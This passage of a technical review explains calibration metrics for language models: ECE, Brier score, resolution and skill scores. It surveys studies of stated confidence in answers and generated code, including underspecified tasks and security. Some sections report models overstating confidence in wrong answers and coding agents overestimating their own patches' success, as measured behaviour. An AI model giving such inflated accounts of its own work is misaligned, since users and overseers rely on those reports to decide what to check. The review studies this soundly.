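$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

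The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $z_i$:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

Suppose that an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the model gives confidence $c$. The expected score is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term does not depend on $c$, and the first is zero only when $c = p$. A model therefore gets the lowest expected score by stating its true chance of being correct. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules, and they can also serve as rewards in training. If the true chance is 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for a stated confidence of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.9 and 0.30 for 1.0. Squaring the difference is essential because with the plain difference $|c - z|$, the expected score would be 0.42 for an honest 0.7 and 0.30 for a claim of complete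 certainty.

The term $p(1-p)$ also explains why, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes, the Brier score usually stays above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. A fair coin toss is unpredictable, so a calibrated forecast of 0.5 still scores 0.25.

### Three models with the same ten answers

Suppose that three models each give the same ten answers, six of them correct, but state different confidence.

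| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.6 on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.9 on five correct answers, 0.3 on the other five, one of which is correct | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.92 |

For model C, the answers with a confidence of 0.9 are all correct, a gap of 0.1. Of those with 0.3, one in five is correct, which is also a gap of 0.1, so the ECE is 0.10. Its Brier score is

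$$\frac{5 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 0.49 + 4 \times 0.09}{10} = 0.09.$$

There are $6 \times 4 = 24$ pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Model C gives the correct answer higher confidence in 20 pairs and gives both answers equal confidence in the other four. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92.

Model B has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't show the user which four answers are wrong. With model C, a user who checks only the five answers marked 0.3 finds every mistake. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) calls B's behaviour "bucket collapse": every answer gets the overall success rate as its confidence, which makes the ECE misleadingly good.

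A formula published by Murphy in 1973, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies to language models, separates the two qualities that the Brier score combines. If $\overline{\text{acc}}$ is the overall share of correct answers, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b - \overline{\text{acc}})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\overline{\text{acc}}\,(1-\overline{\text{acc}})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

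Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the confidence levels separate answers that are usually correct from those that are usually wrong. The uncertainty term is 0.24 for all three models. A's score is 0.09 − 0 + 0.24, B's is 0 − 0 + 0.24, and C's is 0.01 − 0.16 + 0.24. Resolution, which ECE ignores, accounts for all of C's advantage over B and two thirds of its advantage over A. The formula is exact only if all answers in a bin have the same confidence.

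### Bins, small samples and round numbers

Wide bins can hide errors because overconfidence in some answers and underconfidence in others cancel out. If we put all ten of model C's answers into a single bin, its ECE falls from 0.10 to 0, because its average confidence is 0.6 and six answers are correct. Narrow bins contain few answers, so accuracy can differ from confidence by chance. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.5, has an expected ECE of 0.12, compared with 0.01 for 1,000 such answers.

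Researchers choose the bins for ECE in several ways. A good model seldom reports low confidence, which leaves the lower bins nearly empty, so *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses bins that each hold the same number of answers. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. The number of bins does not always matter much. When *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recalculated the ECE of Llama 3 on non-English questions, every setting from 10 to 25 bins gave a result between 22.8% and 23.3%.

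Models tend to state round numbers, which makes binning harder. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 in 68% of cases and was right in only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did.

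Round numbers often fall on the edge of a bin. Suppose a model states 0.90 for 20 answers, all correct, and 0.95 for another 20, of which 17 are correct. If the two values are in separate bins, the ECE is 0.10. If both are in the top bin, the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin are both 0.925, and the ECE is 0.

A coarser scale may help a little. With a scale from 0 to 20, every model's confidence separated right from wrong answers somewhat better, after adjusting for question difficulty. On Dai and Wang's measure, where 1 is ideal, GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. Less familiar scales gave worse results. When the researchers asked for a number between 3 and 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's responses fell clearly outside the range.

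### Comparing models with different accuracy

A model's ECE and Brier score depend on its accuracy as well as on how it states confidence. Suppose that two models always state 0.9, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. The first has an ECE of 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.17, and the second has 0.30 and 0.33. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find this effect across 40 comparisons between pairs of models. The larger the more accurate model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's (a correlation of −0.67).

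Their remedies compare models at equal accuracy. One uses only questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another gives more weight to the stronger model's mistakes until its weighted accuracy matches the weaker model's. With these controls, many apparent advantages in calibration shrank, and the ranking of the two models often reversed.

The uncontrolled score is still the relevant one for a user. If two models always state 0.9, the one that is right 80% of the time is less misleading than the one that is right 60% of the time. The controlled comparison tests whether the stronger model is better at recognising its mistakes or just makes fewer of them.

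A simple correction is to compare each Brier score with the score for always stating the model's overall accuracy $a$, as model B does. This gives the skill score

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{a(1-a)},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does no better than B and negative for a worse one. Model A's skill score is −0.38 and model C's is 0.63.

### Turning words into numbers

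Researchers usually turn "probably" into a number by asking people what it means. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated the certainty of whole sentences. They gave "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" between 45 and 65 out of 100, and a sentence beginning "I'm positive that" between 85 and 95.

An average can hide large disagreements about what a word means. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. People also assign a higher probability to the same word when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. A reader may therefore think a "possible" bug is more likely in a first draft than in a widely used library.

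Models interpret most of these words much as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a number for each of 11 expressions. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but gave them somewhat higher values. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 in the human studies. The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate conversation what number the word meant. The strongest models gave a number close to the original, while a few others did no better than chance.

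A model that defines "very likely" correctly may still use it for answers that are not very likely to be correct. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the numerical values that people assign to 115 such expressions. They then fitted a second set of values to GPT-4o's answers to science questions, choosing those that best predicted whether an answer containing each expression was correct.

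| Expression | Value from human ratings | Value fitted to GPT-4o's correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The fitted values for individual expressions are probably unreliable. They imply that readers should trust "I think" more than "very likely" when GPT-4o uses them, but "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all received exactly 0.355, which suggests that the data were insufficient to distinguish them. The fitting method also pulls expressions with similar spelling towards each other, which would include "likely" and "unlikely". The evidence is stronger that fitted values work better overall than human ones. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's wording had an AUROC of 0.41 with the human values, which is worse than chance, and about 0.6 with the fitted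 ones.

### Does the wording match the model's internal uncertainty?

A model's stated confidence may not match the uncertainty its behaviour suggests. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) measures this mismatch. A language model splits a response into claims and rates how decisively each one is worded. The researchers then sample more responses to the same question and check how many support each claim. If a claim is worded with near certainty but only six of ten samples support it, the wording overstates the model's consistency.

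This property, called faithfulness, differs from calibration. If all of a model's programs delete every copy of a repeated number and its answer expresses certainty that the user wants this, the wording is faithful. It is also overconfident, because the task description allows keeping the first copy.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a probe, like the one for judges in the previous section, to predict from a model's hidden state whether its answer was correct. In both model families tested, the probe had almost no reliability error and better resolution than the models' stated confidence, which was systematically too high. The hidden states therefore contained information about correctness that the stated confidence did not convey. The models may not have been able to report this information, since extracting it required training the probe on answers already marked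 right or wrong.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of two small open models that raise stated confidence. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly but confidently and replaced its answer with the right one, changing nothing else in the conversation. In the cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence, they traced which components had been raising it and found a small group, mostly in the middle and later layers. Adjusting ten of them lowered the ECE on a set of factual questions from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama-3.2-3B. However, they applied the same adjustment to every answer, and lowering confidence everywhere can greatly reduce ECE without helping users tell right answers from wrong ones, as the difference between models A and B shows.

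### Where current models stand

ConfidenceBench, a benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, compares 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter test spatial reasoning, a quarter require precise calculation, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest ask for facts meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times. One volunteer also answered them all, with internet access and one minute per question.

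The table shows a selection of the results. The skill scores are calculated from the published accuracy and Brier scores.

| Answerer | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Skill score (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.35 |
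| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | −0.48 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro share the best Brier score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's score owes more to its higher accuracy. After adjusting for accuracy, the volunteer ranks first. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better if it had stated 55% certainty every time.

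The benchmark's baseline is 0.1875, the expected Brier score for guessing at random and stating 25%. Five models did worse, but this alone does not show that they were badly calibrated. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is well calibrated and more accurate than random guessing, yet it scores 0.24, which is worse than the baseline.

On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% certainty but were right far more often than that. They may have been too cautious, or the answer options may have contained unintended clues. With only 200 questions and one volunteer, small differences near the top of the table mean little.

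Calibration is much worse on harder tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, November 2026) reported how well GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra predicts its own success on open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model chose 100 conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, then gave a probability for each. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated and had the model attempt the other 87. It solved nine, or 10.3%, although its average stated probability was 61.7%.

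The Brier score was 0.351, while stating 10.3% for every problem would have scored 0.093. Part of this overconfidence may come from the selection, because the model picked problems that looked solvable to it and so would tend to include those whose difficulty it had underestimated. Its probabilities were better as a ranking, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, though, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC is roughly 0.5 to 0.9, using the standard error formula from the section on automated judges.

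Underspecification can affect the measurement. Two more of the model's answers were correct for the problem as the researchers had written it, but only because that version omitted a condition, and they did not settle the conjecture that the original authors meant. Khaitan and colleagues excluded both answers. Counting them as successes lowers the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.66 among the 92 conjectures that were open when the model gave its probabilities.

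### More confidence in their own answers

Part of the overconfidence seems to come from training. Developers train a model to predict text, then to follow instructions and hold conversations. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models before and after this second stage on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but the ECE of the token probabilities rose by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format raised the ECE by another 2.7 points.

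They then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model the four options one at a time, either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the option was to be correct. The table shows how much higher the average confidence was when the option appeared as the model's own reply.

| How the researchers obtained the confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
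|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Seven-word scale | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. For the open models, it totaled between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

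Some extra confidence would be reasonable in ordinary use. If a model is right 70% of the time, its choice of an answer is evidence for that answer. In this experiment, however, the researchers had inserted all four options, so presenting one as the model's choice was no evidence that it was correct. The difference also appeared in three other sets of questions, at about 8 to 20 points on average. A user can apply this finding by pasting a model's answer into a new message and asking how likely it is to be correct, without mentioning its source. This lowered overconfidence in the experiments, but it does not make a model notice a reading of the question that it has missed.

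### Does stated confidence guide decisions?

A model that can estimate its chance of being wrong should answer less often when mistakes are expensive. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and declining to answer earns 0. If the chance of being correct is $c$, answering is worthwhile when

$$c - (1-c)\lambda \ge 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

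If the penalty for a mistake is 1 point, the model should answer when it is at least 50% confident. If the penalty is 10 points, the threshold is 91%, and if it is 100 points, the threshold is 99%.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt stated the penalty, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, and allowed the model to decline to answer. The questions came from three collections, the hardest being Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many fields.

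With the penalty, the models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 points or more, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning switched on stated an average confidence of 76%, well below the threshold for answering, and its decisions matched the rule in only 12% of cases. Instructing it to use its confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The points existed only in the prompt, so models might behave differently when a mistake has real consequences, but an explicit scoring rule should be one of the easier cases for acting on confidence.

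One reason may be that models have learned from tests that never reward declining to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it.

Wang and colleagues also applied the rule outside the models, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether to count its answer. This raised all ten models' scores on the hardest questions. With penalties of at least 10 points, GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. Their ECE on these questions was between 0.47 and 0.85, so even a program that follows the rule exactly will accept too many wrong answers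 if it relies on their stated confidence.

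## How well calibrated is confidence in generated code when the task is unclear?

A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be correct, so it means little until we know what counts as correct. For generated code, "correct" can mean that the program passes the hidden tests, matches the description, or does what the user meant. When the description is complete and the tests are good, a program that meets one of these standards usually meets all three. On an underspecified task, a program can meet one and fail another. For example, a program that keeps the first copy of each repeated number matches the description of the duplicates task, but it fails tests that accept only [1, 3, 5], and only some users will have wanted it.

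Studies differ in what they count as correct code. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) asks models how likely a program is to pass all the tests, so on an underspecified task the model has to guess which reading the test author had in mind. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* counts code as correct if it matches the user's intent, but assumes that the hidden tests fully define this intent. Wei and colleagues study only tasks with a single correct behaviour, so the model does not have to choose between readings.

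### When 95% should be 47.5%

Suppose that the two readings of the duplicates task are equally likely, and that a model correctly codes whichever reading it picks 95% of the time. If a program for the other reading counts as wrong, the chance of giving the user the intended program is

$$0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.475.$$

A model that states 95% confidence in its code is perfectly calibrated when the code is judged against the text of the description, with an expected Brier score of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. When the code is judged against what users meant, the model is overconfident and its expected Brier score is 0.475, which is ten times as high and worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%.

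If $\pi$ is the chance that the model chooses the intended reading of the task and $s$ is the chance that it codes that reading correctly, the chance of success is $\pi s$. Better programming raises only $s$, so the chance of success can't exceed $\pi$. Several small gaps in a description can together make $\pi$ low. If three independent points are left open and the model guesses each one correctly 80% of the time, then $\pi = 0.8^3 \approx 0.51$, and the chance of success is at most about 51%.

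The table shows how the model's response changes the result in the example with two equally likely readings.

| Response | Chance that the user gets the intended program |
|---|---|
| Picks a reading silently | 47.5% |
| States its assumption, and 80% of the users who wanted the other reading object | 85.5% |
| Asks first, and the user knows the answer | 95% |
| Writes a program for each reading, and the user picks the right one | 95% |

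The second figure is 0.475 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95, where the added term covers users who object and get a second program. Stating the assumption does not make the first program more likely to be the intended one, but it does change the claim being made. "If you want to keep the first copy, I am 95% sure this works" is well calibrated, unlike "I am 95% sure this is what you want."

### Which scores capture which uncertainty

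$\pi$ corresponds to uncertainty about what the user wants, and $s$ to uncertainty about whether the code works. The usual confidence scores capture one better than the other.

| Score | What the user wants | Whether the code works |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities before the model writes any code | May reflect an unclear description | Cannot reflect mistakes the model has yet to make |
| Token probabilities of the finished program | Only if the model wavers where the readings diverge | Partly |
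| Agreement between sampled programs | Only for readings that the model itself uses | Only for mistakes that vary between samples |
| Stated confidence | Depends on the question | Depends on the question |
| Probe on hidden states | Only if its training labels reflect users' intentions | Yes, if its training labels reflect working code |

The first row follows the distinction in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) between signals from the prompt and signals from the program. On the second row, *Code-MUE* (2026) points out that a model can be confident about the next keyword while remaining uncertain about the overall logic. Once a model has begun a loop that keeps first copies, the remaining tokens are probable whether or not the user wanted that loop. Agreement between samples fails as a signal under semantic collapse, when all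 the programs make the same guess.

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) combines three signals: the model's uncertainty about individual tokens, whether its outlines of the algorithm agree, and whether its programs behave alike. Across five models, the combination raised the average AUROC for predicting correctness to 0.776, from 0.696 for the best method borrowed from work on ordinary text. Comparing outlines helps distinguish errors in the plan from errors in the code. But if a task doesn't say which duplicate to keep and every outline keeps the first, the outlines will agree and the comparison won't reveal the other reading.

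### Failing programs with high confidence

In October 2026, Rathnasuriya and Yang tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. They compared the average token probability of programs that passed the tests with that of programs that failed, and checked whether the most confident tenth of a model's programs passed more often than the rest. The table shows four of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark.

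| Model and benchmark | Average token probability: passing / failing programs | Pass rate: all programs / most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, MBPP+ | 0.925 / 0.919 | 46.0% / 65.8% |
| OpenCoder, MBPP+ | 0.924 / 0.922 | 71.2% / 71.1% |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 0.943 / 0.956 | 6.5% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.897 / 0.920 | 8.2% / 0% |

On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder assigned higher confidence to programs that failed than to those that passed. The most confident tenth of each model's programs contained no passing ones, while a random tenth would have contained about seven for CodeLlama and nine for Qwen2.5-Coder. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested 23 scores for detecting failures, 17 that use the generated program and six that use only the prompt. None had an AUROC above 0.70 on HumanEval+ or MBPP+, and the best score varied by model and benchmark.

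Rescaling the confidence scores to match past success rates made them look much better without making them more useful. For CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, the Brier score fell from 0.856 to 0.061, but the skill score was only 0.001, which means the rescaled scores predicted success hardly better than using the overall pass rate every time. *Beyond Confidence* reports a similar result for models that classify existing code as defective or vulnerable. Rescaling usually improved their calibration but did not consistently help in deciding which predictions to accept.

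Training OpenCoder to follow instructions made it more confident in its mistakes. On MBPP+, the average token probability of its failing programs rose from 0.869 to 0.922, but that probability distinguished passing programs from failing ones about as well as before. Rathnasuriya and Yang also told the models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". OpenCoder still wrote a program that checked for a sum of two squares when the task was to check for a difference. The researchers report the same tendency in all four models but give no rates.

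Some of these confident failures may come from the task descriptions instead of the code. Each model made 50 attempts at each of the 378 MBPP+ tasks and failed every attempt on between about 45 and 90 of them. For example, a model that always returns the largest number of any kind, instead of the largest integer, will fail every attempt at the MBPP task about the "maximum value" of a mixed list, though it can be justifiably confident in its code. The study does not separate such tasks from those that were too hard.

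### Agents that predict their own success

Larger models are also overconfident on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents attempt 100 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A second copy of the same model then inspected each finished patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. The second copy could read the code but not run the tests.

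| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Unfair tests could explain part of the gap, but not all of it. OpenAI's audit later judged 27.4% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks to be broken. Even if the tests for 27 of the 100 tasks had wrongly rejected a good patch from every model, the success rates would rise to only 62%, 49% and 54%, still below the estimates. Using the 34.1% that OpenAI's engineers considered broken, this extreme assumption would only just account for Claude's gap and would not account for the other two.

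The models' estimates ranked the tasks slightly better before the work, when the models had only the description and the existing code, than after it. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. One case suggests how seeing a patch might mislead a model. The task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The model first estimated 45% because it lacked the exact name that the underlying software uses for the setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible patch, apparently because the patch supplied a name, but the patch failed.

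Prompting the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates fell by almost the same amount for good and bad patches, so they were no more useful for deciding which patches to trust. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for bad patches and 8 for good ones, but this difference could be due to chance. A search for bugs will not find a wrong guess about what the user wanted unless the reviewer also questions the task description.

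### Confidence in single lines

A confidence score for each line could help users decide which lines to check. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* tests such scores on programs that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote for problems from four collections. When a program failed its tests, stronger models repaired it with as few changes as possible, using the failed tests and, where available, a reference solution. Lines changed by the smallest repair count as wrong and should have low confidence scores.

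The table shows skill scores for single lines. A score of 0 means no better than always giving the overall share of correct lines as the confidence. The second figure in each cell is the score after rescaling.

| Source of the confidence | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | −0.34 / 0.03 | −1.18 / 0.01 |
| Agreement between samples | −0.13 / 0.13 | 0.01 / 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | −0.18 / 0.17 | −0.72 / 0.10 |
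| Probe using a small separate model | 0.17 / 0.19 | 0.30 / 0.31 |

The probe was the only method with a clearly positive score for both models before rescaling. It uses the hidden states of a small model (0.5 billion parameters), so it also works for GPT-4o, whose own hidden states are not public. But it did much worse when tested on a collection it had not been trained on, with scores for GPT-4o's programs ranging from −0.47 to 0.06 before rescaling. Part of its success on the mixed data probably came from recognising which collection a program belonged to, since some collections are much harder than others.

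One of GPT-4o's mistakes shows why these labels are ambiguous when the task is unclear. The task was to rotate the digits of a number, but to reverse them if the shift was greater than the number of digits. GPT-4o wrote "greater than or equal to", which is wrong, and the repair changed that comparison. If the description had only said "if the shift is too large", GPT-4o's line would have been a reasonable choice, but the tests would still have rejected it, and the repair and the label would have been the same. A method that learns from such labels therefore learns to predict which lines the tests will reject, whether those lines contradict the description or are reasonable readings of an unclear one.

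That doesn't necessarily make the score less useful. A user who sees low confidence in the line that determines which numbers to keep will look at that line, and may notice that the description didn't specify which ones to keep.

### Confidence in revisions

When a model revises existing code, the choice of standard can change which revisions count as correct. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, tested 14 open models on 777 bugs, 1,041 security flaws and 900 comments from code reviewers. They used three standards:

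- Exact match: the revision is the same as the developer's own, apart from spacing.
- Edit progress: the revision brings the code closer to the developer's version.
- Checks passed: an automatic code checker no longer reports the security flaw and reports no new one.

If a reviewer asks for a clearer variable name, a model may choose a good name that differs from the developer's. The revision is then wrong under exact match, although it does what the reviewer asked. An incomplete repair can be right under edit progress, where any value above zero counts as a success. If the original code needs ten edits to match the developer's version and the revision leaves four, the progress is (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6. A confidence score that is well calibrated for one standard may therefore be far too high or too low for another.

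Under all three standards, the probability of the least likely token in a revision was better calibrated than an average over all tokens. Lin and colleagues had expected this because most of a revision is routine, and a few decisions determine whether it is right. They add that a token can also have a low probability because several continuations are equally good, as with a variable name. On an underspecified task, a low-probability token might mark a decision that the user should make, a harmless choice, or a likely mistake, and the probability alone does not show which.

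### Confidence in security

Users usually want secure code even if they do not ask for it. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, collected 36,000 programs from three models for 100 Python tasks in which a particular security flaw is easy to introduce. They counted a program as secure only if it passed its functional tests and withstood the attacks in a second set of tests.

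| Model | Secure programs | ECE of stated confidence | Insecure programs rated at least 80% likely to be secure, as a share of all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% to 15% | 0.46 | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% to 17% | 0.25 | 18% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5% to 7% | 0.41 | 38% |

Token probabilities were worse, with an ECE of about 0.80 for the two models that provide them. A third method had an ECE of almost zero, but its confidence in each program was the share of the task's 20 programs that passed the tests, so it needs the test results it is supposed to predict.

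The figures for stated confidence probably exaggerate the problem, because the prompt asked how likely the code was to be secure "assuming the code passes functional tests", but programs that failed those tests counted as insecure. If half of a model's programs worked and half of the working ones were secure, the right answer would be 50%, but only 25% of the programs would count as secure. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore look overconfident by 25 points. As expected, calibration improved when Siddiq and colleagues kept only the programs that worked.

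The models' estimates of whether their code worked at all were also far too high, and the mismatch does not explain this. The expected calibration error (ECE) of these estimates was 0.42 to 0.44 for Gemini, 0.55 to 0.59 for GPT-4o-mini and about 0.77 for Qwen.

Security estimates were also worse for larger projects. In a second experiment, the models had to repair known flaws in real projects, with 125 tasks in four programming languages. The ECE rose from 0.41 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.16 to 0.72 for Gemini and from 0.24 to 0.73 for Qwen. (The starting values for this comparison come from a separate analysis of the 100 Python tasks, which gives lower figures than the table above.)

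### Does confidence fall when details are missing?

The most direct test would be to ask a model how confident it is about a coding task, then delete some details from the description and ask again. A search found no such experiments. The studies above measure confidence on fixed descriptions, while those that remove details measure success rates and clarifying questions instead.

Existing benchmarks supply most of what such an experiment needs. On Larbi and colleagues' ambiguous HumanEval tasks, GPT-4's success rate fell by 39 points, so a calibrated GPT-4 would have lowered its average confidence by the same amount. Newer models make the comparison cleaner because they seldom fail for lack of programming skill. In *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 89% of the complete HumanEval tasks at the first attempt and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 91%. Both solved the rest after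 seeing which tests had failed. But newer models may have memorized these well-known tasks and could fill in the deleted details from memory.

A calibrated model would lower its confidence only when deleting details from a task makes its code less likely to be correct. On the tasks that Pu and colleagues shortened, it would lower its confidence most where agents always failed and hardly at all where they reliably supplied the missing details. Confidence should sometimes rise. On some problems in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, removing a stated limit on the input led the model to replace a faster but faulty program with a simpler one that worked.

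The nearest existing experiment concerns online shopping and simulated household chores. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) removed necessary details from half of the tasks. At each step, the agent rated its confidence in its next action and, separately, how incomplete the request seemed. It asked the user a question if the incompleteness rating reached a threshold. With a single rating, low confidence on "find me a shirt" could mean either that many shirts look suitable or that the user did not give a size, and only the missing size calls for a question.

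Matsnev evaluated the questions with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. Across five models, asking for two numbers instead of one raised F1 on the household tasks by 73%. The improvement is large partly because the starting score was low. If the 73% compares average scores, the average F1 with one number was at most 0.58, because F1 cannot exceed 1. An agent that asked a question about every task would have scored 0.67, since half of the tasks were incomplete. The experiment supports asking about the request separately, but it does not show whether a model's confidence in its code would fall when a description is incomplete.

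### Developers overestimate code from vague requests

People who use these models also have to judge whether the code is correct. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (November 2026), Onagh and Nayebi reported an experiment with 72 people who had taken a course on software requirements. Each used ChatGPT-4o to write one of two Python programs from a deliberately vague description. One program had to suggest meeting times within "typical working hours", and the other had to check whether a set of requests could be met with limited resources.

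Onagh and Nayebi randomly assigned 24 people to each of three groups. The first group could start prompting immediately. The second had to write a structured specification first, with the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and examples of acceptable behaviour. The third had to write a "constraint-complete" specification first, which also covered what must always hold, what must never happen, unusual inputs and how to break ties. Everyone wrote at least five tests, confirmed that the program passed them, and predicted how it would do on 33 hidden tests.

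| Specification | Hidden tests passed (calculated) | Average prediction (calculated) | Prediction minus result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None required | 35% | 58% | +22.8 points |
| Structured | 40% | 46% | +5.7 points |
| Constraint-complete | 66% | 43% | −22.2 points |

The third group wrote much better programs than the first group but had lower expectations for them. Writing down unusual cases probably made people aware of more ways a program could fail. The first group had also tested their programs, but they may have tested them only against their own reading of the task.

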